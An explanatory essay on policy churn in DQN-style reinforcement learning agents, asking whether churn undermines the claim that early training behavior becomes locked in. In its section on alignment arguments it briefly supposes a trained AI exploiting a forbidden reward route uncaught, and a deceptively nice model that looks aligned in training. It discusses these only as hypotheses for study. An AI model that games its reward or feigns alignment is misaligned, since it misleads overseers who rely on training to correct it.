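# Policy churn and value instability as evidence against the lock-in of early behavior in reinforcement learning

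## The claim that early behavior becomes fixed, and how value-based agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. People who try to predict how such agents will turn out often rely on the claim that what an agent learns first tends to stay, because later training builds on it instead of replacing it. This claim is called "early lock-in" for short.

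Value-based agents, a well-studied family, seem to contradict the claim that early behavior becomes fixed, because their preferred actions change so often during training. These agents learn a score for every available action and mostly take the one with the highest score. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured such agents on Atari games and found that a single training update changes the top-scoring action in about a tenth of all situations. A full run contains some ten million updates. Whether these agents really escape their early behavior depends on how they learn and on what exactly early training is supposed to fix.

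### States, actions and values

At each step, the agent is in a state, which for an Atari agent is roughly what the screen shows. It takes an action, such as a joystick move, and the environment returns a reward (here, points) and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent's aim is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Value-based methods usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

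Value-based agents learn action values, or Q-values. In the standard notation, which Bista (2026) uses in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, s is a state, a is an action and r is a reward. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and the greedy policy always takes it. The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state.

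Given the exact Q-values of any policy, switching to the greedy action in every state produces a policy that is at least as good. This step is called *policy improvement*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that if the new policy is no better in any state, the original policy was already optimal. A learning agent has only estimates of the Q-values, so switching to the greedy action can make its policy worse. Its greedy action can change because it has found something better or because an estimate fluctuated.

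A purely greedy learner can also get stuck on a worse action. Suppose lever A gives 1 point, lever B gives 10, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both. If it happens to pull A first, its estimate for A rises above 0, so A becomes the greedy action and the agent pulls it forever. The estimate for B never changes because the agent never pulls B. No experiment is needed to show this early lock-in, but it requires starting estimates that are too low, no randomness in the choice of action, and separately stored estimates, so that learning about A doesn't change the estimate for B.

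The usual remedy, ε-greedy exploration, addresses the second condition. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. In the standard agent that Schaul and colleagues studied, ε starts higher, falls during the first 2% of training and then stays at 0.01. At that rate, an agent with two levers that prefers A would still pull B about once in two hundred tries, which is enough to find the 10 points eventually.

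### One update, worked through

Atari games have far too many states for a table with one entry per state and action. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out one Q-value per action. Training runs as a loop. The agent plays, ε-greedily, and stores every step in a replay buffer as a record of state, action, reward and next state. Every so often the training program draws a random batch of these records. For each one it computes a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The temporal-difference error is the gap between that target and the network's current estimate, and the program adjusts the network's weights to shrink it:

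temporal-difference error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

The target contains another estimate, so the network learns partly from its own guesses, which is called bootstrapping. If the same network computed both the estimate and the target, each update would also move the target. DQN therefore computes targets with a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that stays frozen between refreshes. Schaul and colleagues ran a variant, DoubleDQN, in which the current network picks the best next action and the target network scores it. Their network has 1.7 million weights. They update it on a batch of 32 records every 16 frames of play and refresh the target network every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates. The records in the buffer come from older versions of the policy and include random moves, while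 the target assumes greedy play from the next state on. Learning about one policy from data generated by another is called off-policy learning.

A single update can change the greedy action. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each update corrects a fifth of the error. In one state, the estimated values are 2.0 for left and 1.9 for right, so left is the greedy action. On a random exploratory move, the agent goes right, receives 1 point, and lands in a state where the target network's best value is 2.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, so the error is 2.8 − 1.9 = 0.9. A fifth of that is 0.18, which raises the estimate for right to 2.08 and makes right the greedy action.

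The agent will now go right almost every time it comes back, which looks like the start of a habit, but the change is easy to undo. If its next two visits lead to the same place but don't earn the point, the target is only 1.8, and the estimate for right falls to 2.02 and then 1.98, which makes left the greedy action again.

In a table, the update would change only that one estimate. In a neural network, the same weights produce the values for every state, so changing them to correct one estimate also changes others. Another state in the game may have estimates of 3.00 and 2.98, and raising the lower one by 0.03 changes the greedy action there, even though that state was not part of the update. This turnover in greedy actions from update to update is called policy churn, and much of it happens outside the batch and does not improve the policy. It also breaks the third condition of the lever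 trap, because learning about A can now change the estimate for B. Bista lists the assumption that the convergence of table-based methods carries over to neural networks among the common pitfalls of the subject.

### Why early training might matter anyway

The most careful case for early influence comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as how strongly a model's behavior depends on the details of its training procedure and the course that learning takes. Their main reason for thinking that early training could matter is that a feature the network learns early can do a job well enough to remove the pressure to learn a different one, even if the later feature would have been better or would have behaved differently in new situations.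 The order of learning then affects the final model.

Hebbar and Hubinger add that early features might "kill gradients", leaving later training no error signal to work with. Some abilities also consist of a long chain of parts, none of which is useful alone, and training may never assemble them if a cruder solution already exists. But they also consider it possible that abrupt reorganizations happen late in training, when a new and more efficient circuit (a part of the network that carries out one computation) wipes out the clumsy early ones. In one of their diagrams, a model appears to have settled into one of two end states, C or D, until a component E arises late and destroys both, along with any safety property that came with C. They call themselves mostly agnostic about which picture is right, and they published the post to get people to run the experiments.

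Other writers make stronger claims. Ajeya Cotra, in the appendices to Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company training a capable model named Alex with human feedback. If Alex tries a forbidden way of getting reward even once, even as exploration, and nobody catches it, the resulting update strengthens whatever inclination led to the act. Cotra thinks a later penalty may not be enough to reverse that inclination. Shard theory, a research program that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, went further still in late 2022. It held that the values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path of its training under almost all then-current reinforcement learning methods.

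Cotra's mechanism begins like the worked example above, where rewarding a move once made it more likely. But that habit lasted only until the next two disappointments. For a behavior to become fixed, as her argument requires, something must prevent such disappointments or stop them from weakening the behavior.

Path dependence also differs from lock-in. Hebbar and Hubinger separate two questions: how well a model halfway through training predicts the final model, and how well one training run predicts another with slightly different settings. Early lock-in concerns the first question. A run could be extremely sensitive to its early steps although nothing from those steps survives, and churn might even increase that sensitivity. Conversely, every run might learn the same thing early and keep it, which would be lock-in without path dependence between runs. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open how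 the two are related.

### Four things that might lock in

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties they group together are correlated, but warn that these properties could vary separately. Early lock-in likewise covers at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

**Lock-in of actions** is the claim that an agent keeps doing in a given state what it learned to do there early in training. One can test this by comparing the greedy actions of copies of the agent saved early and late in training, on the same set of states. If an early copy agrees with the late copy from its own run no more than with the late copy from an unrelated run, nothing specific to that run has persisted. A high rate of change in greedy actions per update is strong evidence against this version of the claim, but not conclusive, because an agent could switch between left and right every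 few updates and still favor left nine times out of ten, both around the millionth update and around the ten-millionth.

In lock-in of data, early actions determine which states the agent visits and so what enters its replay buffer, and the agent cannot learn about what never enters the buffer. The lever trap works this way. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), a post about language models, makes the general point that exploration determines which policies the reward ever evaluates. Evidence against this kind of lock-in would be two copies of one agent that have different early experience, continue under the same rules, and end up visiting the same states and earning the same scores. A changed action that leads back to the same state a moment later would be weak evidence.

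A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. In this version of the lock-in claim, early training makes the network a worse learner, regardless of the agent's current behavior. The related term "primacy bias" refers to an agent's tendency to overweight early experience. It is named after the primacy effect in human psychology, which Mila's *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. The test is to train a network from late in training and a freshly initialized one on the same new data. If the old network learns as fast and as well, this version of the claim is false for that agent. The size of the network's churn is little evidence either way, because its outputs can change a lot at every update without moving towards the target.

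Alignment researchers worry most about the version of this claim that concerns goals. An agent may learn early to pursue a proxy that goes along with reward in training but not elsewhere, and may keep pursuing it as it grows more capable. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy in half of all runs, and ask whether one could pause a run early and predict which proxy it will end up with. Testing the agent at several points in training, in situations where the proxy and reward diverge, would answer this. If its goal at the midpoint didn't predict its goal at the end, that would be evidence against this version of the claim. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* suggests this may happen in language models, arguing that the character a model acquires in earlier training can drift substantially during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't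 measure the drift.

An agent's actions can change while its goal stays the same. For example, an agent that wants to reach the top-left corner of a grid can go up and then left, or left and then up, and may switch between the two at every update. Different goals can also produce the same actions. In the post's example, a model that is nice and a model that is deceptively nice behave identically in training.

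### The argument from churn

Schaul and colleagues discuss policy churn as a matter of exploration and learning dynamics. They do not conclude that it is evidence against early lock-in as a whole, so that argument is a reconstruction and not anyone's published position.

1. If early behavior becomes fixed, the greedy action in a given state should rarely change once the agent has learned it.
2. In DQN-style agents the greedy action changes in about a tenth of states after one update, and it goes on changing after the agent's score has stopped rising.
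3. Much of this change occurs in states outside the training batch and is not aimed at improvement, so it is not the occasional correction of a mistake that a believer in lock-in could allow for.
4. Therefore the greedy actions of these agents do not become fixed.
5. If greedy actions do not become fixed, then neither do the other things that early training might fix: the data the agent sees, its capacity to learn, and its goals.
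6. What holds for these agents holds for reinforcement learning agents in general.
7. Therefore early behavior does not become fixed in reinforcement learning.

Premises 2 and 3 are measurements, and the step to 4 is nearly safe, though an action that keeps flipping may also keep flipping back. The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Each of the other three versions has its own test, and the agent in the grid that alternates between two routes to the same corner is already a counterexample for the version about goals. Churn bears most directly on the version about data, but only when a changed action alters where the agent ends up.

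Premise 6 assumes that findings about churn generalize across agents and tasks. Schaul and colleagues found similar rates of churn in two quite different agents, DoubleDQN and the recurrent agent R2D2, but both are value-based and played Atari. They also had one preliminary result suggesting that churn might be high in actor-critic agents, which learn a policy directly alongside a value estimate.

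## How policy churn is measured and how large it is

The argument from churn starts from a measurement by Schaul and colleagues, who found that the policy changes in about a tenth of all states per update. They compared two policies in each state and averaged the result over states. They also added up the changes over whole training runs. How far these figures support the argument depends on how each step of the measurement works.

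### From one state to a whole run

For a single state s, the measure of change from a policy π to a policy π′ is the total variation distance, a standard way to express how far apart two probability distributions are:

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ · Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The sum is over the actions a available in the state, and the result is the share of probability that moved between actions. Suppose an update changes a policy's probability of going left from 0.7 to 0.4 and its probability of going right from 0.3 to 0.6. Each probability changes by 0.3, so the changes add up to 0.6, and half of that is 0.3. The factor ½ is needed because the sum counts the moved probability twice, once as a decrease for left and once as an increase for right.

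A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so W is 1 if the greedy action changes and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of how much the Q-values changed. A state where Q-values of 3.00 and 2.98 swap places counts as much as one where the agent learns that its preferred action is fatal.

W̄ is the average of W over states. If every state has equal weight, W̄ for two greedy policies is the fraction of states in which the greedy action changed. For example, suppose an agent has ten equally weighted states. The first update changes the greedy action in state 4 from left to right, so W̄ is 0.1. The second update changes state 4 back to left and also changes the action in state 7, so W̄ is 0.2. The third update changes no greedy actions. The cumulative change over the three updates is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3, but the final policy differs from the initial one only in state 7, so W̄ between those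 two policies is 0.1. The other 0.2 comes from state 4 changing and then changing back.

Measured churn also depends on how states are weighted. For deep agents, Schaul and colleagues weight states by how often they appear in the agent's experience. If state 4 made up 28% of that experience and the other nine states 8% each, the same three updates would give churn values of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.

Two further quantities describe a whole run: the cumulative change up to the point P where the agent's performance stops improving, and the average change per update after P, written W̄⁺. Suppose the ten-state agent (with equal weights again) reaches its best score at the third update. Over the next hundred updates, the greedy action changes fifty times in state 4 and never in the other states. The total change is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so W̄⁺ is 0.05. An agent that converged to a fixed policy would have a W̄⁺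 of 0. Here nine of the ten states have converged, but the average doesn't show that.

### The rates in Atari and DM-Lab

Schaul and colleagues measured churn in DoubleDQN and in a variant of R2D2, whose network has memory across frames. They trained each agent on 15 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. They chose the games from the usual 57 to be representative, but favored those that DoubleDQN can play decently, so the churn rates mostly describe agents that are learning something.

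Measuring churn takes little extra computation because both agents already have a target network. One update after each refresh, the target network is one update behind the online network, the copy that training adjusts. At that moment the researchers drew batches of states from the replay buffer and counted how often the two networks preferred different actions. This can be done more than a thousand times in a DoubleDQN run. The buffer holds a million records and each update trains on 32 of them, so almost none of the sampled states were used in the update.

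On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. The updates themselves differ more than these rates do. R2D2 makes one update per 5,000 frames of play, using 2,560 records, while DoubleDQN makes a small update every 16 frames, or about four times per second of game time. The amount of change measured depends on how often the agent updates, so a rate per update can't be read as a rate per amount of experience.

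Churn is usually highest early in training, though not in every game. R2D2's rate drops towards the end of training, unlike DoubleDQN's. In Pong, about 5% of states still changed their greedy action at every update, even after the agent's score had been flat for a long time and its policy was arguably already optimal. At that rate, the average state changes its greedy action once every 20 updates, or about every five seconds of play.

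Low churn doesn't show that an agent has learned well. In Freeway, one run reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and churned much less. In Pong, churn eventually seemed to decay when the researchers switched off random exploration (ε = 0), so the 5% figure depends partly on the training setup.

The highest rate came from DM-Lab, a suite of 3D environments, where R2D2 changed its greedy action in about 20% of states per update. That figure comes from preliminary experiments on six levels with three runs of 10 billion frames each. The researchers suggest that the action set may explain the difference, because an agent in DM-Lab can undo most actions at the next step. Within Atari, they looked at the number of useful actions, the density and size of rewards, and how closely the score tracks survival, but found nothing about a game that clearly predicted its rate.

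### Guesses, and other kinds of learning

Before publishing, Schaul and colleagues informally asked more than 50 deep reinforcement learning practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of all states. The median answer was 1,000. Answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, and the measured value is about 1.

Such a wide spread suggests that many respondents had no firm expectation. But even the median guess is hard to reconcile with the lock-in of actions. A 10% change every 1,000 updates adds up to at least a thousand changes per state over ten million updates, and the measured rate adds up to about a million.

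The researchers compared that total with two learning processes that have much less churn. The first was dynamic programming, which computes exact values from a complete model of the environment and stores them in a table. On a 16 × 16 grid divided into four rooms, they ran value iteration, which improves all the estimates a little in each sweep, and policy iteration, which fully evaluates a policy before switching to the greedy one. The second was an ordinary classifier learning to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with its predicted label probabilities treated as the policy.

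| Learning process | Steps or updates | Cumulative change per state or input |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, grid | 37 | 0.57 |
| Policy iteration, grid | 3 | 1.82 |
| MNIST classifier, trained to 2% error | 1,000–10,000 | about 10 |
| R2D2, Atari | 40,000 | about 2,400 (6% × 40,000) |
| DoubleDQN, Atari | about 10 million | about 1 million |

Changing directly from the first policy to the last would give a total churn of at most 1, so the two exact methods are close to the minimum. Storing values in a table doesn't guarantee low churn. If the two arms of a bandit have nearly equal values, both estimates start far too low, and the learner raises them in turn by small steps, the greedy arm can switch at every update.

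The classifier is a better comparison, since it is also a neural network that learns in small steps. Most of the 100,000-fold gap between its ten changes and DoubleDQN's million comes from the length of the runs, because DoubleDQN makes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates. The classifier changes by roughly 0.1% to 1% per update, so DoubleDQN churns about 10 to 100 times as fast. The two measures also differ slightly. The researchers describe the classifier's total as ten label switches for the average image, but they measured it on probabilities, so it may include many partial shifts. They say that none of these comparisons is like for like.

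Atari games have at most 18 actions, so if the greedy action in a state changes a million times, at least one action must have become greedy more than 55,000 times. Nearly all of the changes are therefore returns to an action that the agent had preferred before and dropped. Like the 0.3 in the ten-state example, the million measures the total change in the policy, not the net change.

### How far the policy gets

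One can measure how far a policy moves by comparing versions that are k updates apart. For R2D2, the share of states with a different greedy action rises quickly with k, then levels off at between 20% and 60% in most games. The policy 100 updates later is hardly more different than the policy 20 updates later. DoubleDQN's results vary more by game. In Gravitar, the change grows with the interval, while in Skiing, one update changes the greedy action in almost as many states as 100 updates do. R2D2's results are also unusual in Skiing, a game it never learned to play well. The greedy action changes in either all of the sampled states or none, which suggests that the agent's Q-values barely depend on the state.

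Schaul and colleagues say the leveling-off is consistent with the hypothesis that only a subset of states churns. Simple models show how strongly the leveling-off supports this hypothesis. Each model has 18 available actions and an average churn rate of 6% per update, and treats every update as an independent draw.

Suppose first that every state churns, and each change replaces the greedy action with one of the other 17 at random. After k updates, the share of states that differ from the start is

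17/18 · (1 − (1 − 0.06 · 18/17)^k)

This is 69% after 20 updates and 94% after 100, which is well above what R2D2 shows and still climbing where R2D2 is flat. Now suppose that every state churns but only toggles between two nearly tied actions. A state then differs from its starting point if it has toggled an odd number of times, and the share is

½ · (1 − (1 − 2 · 0.06)^k)

which is 46% after 20 updates and 50% after 100. This curve is flat where R2D2's is flat and lies inside the measured range, although no state in the model is stable.

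Two variations of the toggling model reach the lower end of the range. In one, only 40% of states toggle, each with a 15% probability per update. In the other, every state toggles but has the same action 90% of the time, so two copies of the policy many updates apart disagree in a given state with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

| Model | After 1 update | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
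| All states, random new action | 6% | 69% | 94% |
| All states, two equal actions | 6% | 46% | 50% |
| 40% of states, two equal actions | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| All states, one action favored 90% of the time | 6% | 18% | 18% |

The leveling-off is therefore strong evidence against random jumps in every state. Greedy actions must keep returning to a few candidates, or many states must keep the same greedy action, or both. Two equally likely candidates per state can't produce more than 50%, so a game that levels off near 60% must have more than two candidates in some states. Three equally likely candidates in every state would give 67%.

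The curve also gives a minimum for the share of states that churn. A state whose greedy action differs after 100 updates must have changed at least once, so at least 20% to 60% of states changed in that time. The curve gives no maximum, because the last two rows of the table are nearly identical even though every state churns in one of them. Telling them apart would require counting the changes in each state.

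The curve also covers only a hundred updates, which is 1/400 of an R2D2 run and about 1/100,000 of a DoubleDQN run. If R2D2's policy also changed permanently in another 0.25% of states every hundred updates, the drift would be too small to see on the curve but could add up to a change in every state over the whole run. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show whether actions learned early in training survive to the end.

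### Later measurements

Tang and Berseth (2024) come closest to an independent replication in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. They trained DoubleDQN with six random seeds on MinAtar, a set of simplified games modeled on Atari. Every thousand updates, they used a batch of states separate from the training batch to compare the current network with copies from up to 20 updates earlier. The share of states whose greedy action changed grew with the number of updates between the networks and exceeded 20%.

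This confirms, with different code and different games, that greedy actions change quickly in states that the update didn't train on, but it doesn't confirm the 9% figure. The total change after twenty updates can't exceed the sum of the changes from each update, so a 20% difference only implies an average rate of at least 1% per update. If every state toggled at random between two equally good actions, a rate of 1.3% would produce that difference. Even 1% is a hundred times the rate implied by the practitioners' median guess.

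Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured other quantities, some of which are also called churn. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, define churn as the change in a network's output for data outside the training batch. It is measured in the units of the output, so it doesn't translate into a share of states. They found that it grows as agents trained on a sequence of tasks lose their ability to learn new ones. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, uses "churn" to mean drift in what the network represents.

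*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses a measure closer to the original one. Its agents learn to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, and it counts the states in which the chosen action differs between one evaluation of the agent and the next. This count misses what happens between evaluations, so state 4 in the ten-state example, where the action changes and then changes back, would count as unchanged. The paper treats large early changes followed by gradual stabilization as a sign of a healthy run. By that standard the Atari agents look unhealthy, because their chosen actions still change in 5% of states per update when their scores are highest.

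Nobody seems to have repeated the single-update measurement on the full Atari games since 2022, so the 9% and 6% rates are still one group's results, from three runs per game.

Divergence between separate training runs is closer to path dependence than to churn. Two runs could both churn at 9% per update around the same typical policy, or could hardly churn at all and settle on different policies. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far the action probabilities of independently trained policies diverge, averaged over the states that such policies visit. Their method makes a policy more random wherever two value estimates within the same run disagree, and it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude on 18 continuous-control tasks.

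Any comparison of two saved copies of an agent picks up churn along with any other differences between them. Copies of R2D2 only 100 updates apart already disagree in 20% to 60% of states, so an early copy and a late copy that disagree in half of all states may differ no more than copies saved 100 updates apart. A test for the lock-in of actions therefore needs the disagreement between copies saved close together as its baseline.

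## Why one update changes actions in states it was not trained on

One DoubleDQN update trains on 32 records, but it changes the greedy action for about 90,000 of the million records in the replay buffer. This churn would be stronger evidence about other reinforcement learning agents if it came from the way neural networks learn than if it came from a quirk of DoubleDQN or from duplicate buttons in Atari games.

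### How a correction spreads

A network's Q-values depend on its weights, written θ. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which Q(s, a) rises as that weight increases. Suppose the training program wants to correct the estimate for action a in state s, where the temporal-difference error is δ. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = α · δ · ∇Q(s, a)

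where α is the step size. Now take a state s̄ and an action ā that were not in the batch. If the weights change only a little, the value there changes by about

ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · Δθ = α · δ · k, where k = ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

The number k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for the two state-action pairs. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their gradients. It is large if the same weights push both values in the same direction, negative if raising one value lowers the other, and zero if the two values depend on separate weights. A table has a separate entry for every estimate, so k is zero between any two of them, and updating one doesn't change the others. Tang and Berseth use this formula to explain churn, leaving out the step size for brevity. For a batch of 32 records, the change is the average of 32 such terms.

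The formula leaves out effects that grow with the square of the weight change, and it assumes plain gradient descent. DoubleDQN uses RMSProp and R2D2 uses Adam, both of which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The exact kernel therefore differs for these agents, but correcting one estimate still changes others through the weights they share.

A changed value doesn't always change the greedy action. If a* is the greedy action in s̄ and b is another action, b takes over when

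ΔQ(s̄, b) − ΔQ(s̄, a*) > Q(s̄, a*) − Q(s̄, b)

The right-hand side is the action gap if b is the second-best action. The left-hand side is the change in the relative values of the two actions, so an update that raises every action's value in a state by the same amount does not change the greedy action.

### A worked example

Suppose a network gives two states, A and B, similar features, as it might for neighboring frames of a game. The features are f(A) = (1, 0.9) and f(B) = (0.9, 1). The Q-value of each action is Q(s, a) = w_a · f(s), with weights w₁ = (0.5, 0.5) for action 1 and w₂ = (0.5, 0.52) for action 2.

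The gradient of Q(s, 1) with respect to w₁ is f(s). The kernel between action 1 in A and action 1 in B is therefore 1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while the kernel between action 1 and action 2 is zero because they share no weights. If the agent tries action 1 in state A with an error of 0.1 and a step size of 0.2, the value of action 1 in B rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.036.

| Estimate | Before the update | After the update |
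|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in A | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Action 2 in A | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Action 1 in B | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Action 2 in B | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The gap in B was 0.02, so the greedy action there changes from 2 to 1, although the agent has learned nothing about B. With a gap of 0.1, the greedy action would have stayed the same. It would also have stayed the same if the two actions had shared weights and the update had raised the value of action 2 in B by 0.03, because the gap would then have changed by only 0.006.

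The kernel between action 1 in A and itself is 1.81, barely more than the 1.8 between A and B. The update therefore moves the estimate for B almost as far as the one it is correcting. Written as a matrix, the kernel values for the two states are

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| **B** | 1.80 | 1.81 |

The matrix's rows are nearly identical, so it is close to losing rank. Training can easily push the two estimates up or down together, but it separates them about 360 times more slowly, because the matrix's two eigenvalues are 3.61 and 0.01. Tang and colleagues trace the growth of churn over a sequence of tasks to a gradual loss of rank in this matrix. A network can thus churn heavily when it distinguishes poorly between states.

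To test whether value changes outside the batch cause the switches, Tang and Berseth trained DoubleDQN with a penalty on the squared difference between the current and previous networks' values on a second random batch. In the MinAtar version of Breakout, this significantly reduced both the value changes and the share of states whose greedy action changed, as the formula predicts. But the penalty doesn't isolate the kernel's effect, since Tang and colleagues later showed that it both weakens the kernel between different records and adjusts the step size.

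### Small action gaps

In many games, one wrong move lowers the return only slightly because the agent can correct it a moment later. With γ = 0.99, an action that only delays everything by one step lowers the value by 1%. In a state worth 10 points, the gap is 0.1, so a network with estimates accurate to within 1% could still rank the two actions in the wrong order.

Schaul and colleagues tested the role of the gap with Advantage Learning, a variant of Q-learning that lowers the values of actions other than the best one. It subtracts a penalty from the usual target:

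penalty = c · (max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and the maximum runs over all actions b. The penalty is zero for the greedy action. For any other action it compounds, because a lower value means a larger penalty next time. If g is the gap that ordinary Q-learning would settle on, Advantage Learning settles on a gap G with G = g + cG, which gives G = g / (1 − c). With c = 0.9, the gap of 0.02 in state B would become 0.2, more than five times the shift of 0.036 that flipped it.

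On five Atari games, Advantage Learning consistently widened action gaps and substantially reduced churn. Action gaps and churn were also related within each algorithm, across games, seeds and stages of training. Small action gaps are therefore part of the cause of churn, at least in these games.

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) give similar evidence from a newer agent and a different method. They added six improvements to Rainbow, a 2018 descendant of DQN, and then removed them one at a time. At the end of training on the game Phoenix, they measured the average action gap and the share of states whose greedy action changed after one update.

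| Agent | Action gap | Policy churn |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.282 | 3.8% |
| Without Munchausen | 0.055 | 11.0% |
| Without IQN | 0.180 | 0.5% |
| Without spectral normalization | 0.274 | 3.3% |
| Without the larger "Impala" network | 0.215 | 4.5% |
| Without max pooling | 0.264 | 4.2% |

The Munchausen method adds a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward. For an action valued well below the best one, this gives roughly the same penalty as Advantage Learning. Removing the term shrank the action gap to a fifth of its size and nearly tripled churn.

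IQN trains the network to predict the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. Removing it, however, shrank the action gap and still reduced churn from 3.8% to 0.5%. The action gap alone therefore can't predict churn, because the size of the shift in relative values matters too. Part of the drop in churn may come from the measurement. IQN estimates each value from a few randomly drawn points of the distribution, so two evaluations with different draws could give different best actions even without an update.

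All these figures are for one game, so they show that a component can have a large effect on churn, but not that it usually does.

### Ruling out other causes

Some actions do the same thing in a given game, so switching between them would be harmless. If such switches caused most churn, policies should churn more in games with many redundant actions, but Schaul and colleagues found no such pattern. R2D2, which always has all 18 actions available, churns no more than DoubleDQN, which has only the ones each game needs.

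They also counted which actions replaced which. In Pong, only up, down and doing nothing matter, but the switches didn't reflect this. In another experiment, they gave R2D2 three unmarked copies of every action. The copies have exactly equal true values, but the agent didn't switch mostly between them, which suggests that the errors in its estimates were large enough to hide that the copies were equal. These counts rule out actions that are redundant throughout a game as the main cause of churn. They are weaker evidence about actions that are equivalent only in some states, which matter for whether churn changes behavior.

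**Changing data.** An agent's policy determines its data, so changed actions could produce new data that changes more actions. To break this loop, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, a quarter of a run, and then made a copy. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy learned from that play without acting itself. The copy's churn stayed high although its data came from a fixed policy, so changing data is not the main cause, though the records in each batch were still chosen at random.

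The copy still learned from bootstrapped targets, which move as the network's own estimates move. In another version, the researchers replaced these with Monte Carlo returns, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each recorded step. This turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning with fixed but noisy targets. Churn was about as high as with Q-learning, which shows that high churn doesn't require bootstrapping. It also doesn't require the feedback that Tang and Berseth describe, in which, they argue, churn from one update distorts the next.

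Of the changes tested in this series, only limiting which layers could train had a large effect on churn. After 50 million frames, the researchers froze all but the last one, two, three or four layers. Churn was lower when fewer layers could change, and the biggest drop came when only the last layer was trainable. In that case, the network is a linear function of fixed features, like the two-state example.

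The example also shows that a linear approximator can still churn. It is not entirely clear why it churned so much less in practice. With only the last layer trainable, updating one action no longer changes the others, and each state's features stay fixed. But the kernel is also a sum over trainable weights, so freezing most of them usually makes it smaller, and the same step size then changes the network's outputs less. Part of the drop may therefore come from slower learning rather than linearity. Comparing the networks at equal learning speed would separate these explanations.

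The researchers also found that plain DQN churns somewhat more than DoubleDQN, but the gap is smaller than those between games or between stages of training. R2D2 differs from DoubleDQN in its network, optimizer, batch size and method of choosing records, yet its churn rate is similar, so the researchers conclude that none of these differences is critical. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because R2D2 changes all of these at once and some of the effects could cancel.

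### From a table to a DQN-like agent

Atari games are too large to solve exactly, so Schaul and colleagues also used CATCH, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. They started from exact value iteration and added the features of DQN step by step, measuring churn before and after each agent's policy became optimal.

Value iteration needed 10 steps and accumulated a change of only 0.09 per state, because several actions are equally good in most states of CATCH and the initial random policy was therefore already close to an optimal one. The next agent also stored its values in a table but learned from experience in small steps. Further agents used networks with one or three hidden layers, and the last ones added a replay buffer, batches of 32 records and more advanced optimizers. Each agent was tuned to learn quickly and run with 100 seeds. Of all the factors varied,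 using a function approximator was by far the most strongly related to churn.

Lowering one agent's step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 over 10,000 steps also reduced the churn that remained after the policy was optimal. This fits the formula, in which the change at an untrained state is proportional to the step size.

A function approximator is not strictly necessary for a rapidly changing policy, though, as the two-armed bandit with nearly equal arms shows. Suppose both arms pay 1, the table starts with estimates of 0 and 0.05, and each update corrects a tenth of the error. If the updates alternate between the arms, the estimates develop as follows:

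| Update | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Greedy arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Arm 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Arm 2 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 2 |
| Arm 1 | 0.19 | 0.145 | 1 |
| Arm 2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 2 |

The greedy arm switches at every update, because the arm updated last always has the higher estimate. By the time both estimates are within 1% of the true value, it has switched about 90 times. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting difference of 0.005, it switches about 900 times, so the total policy change can be made arbitrarily large.

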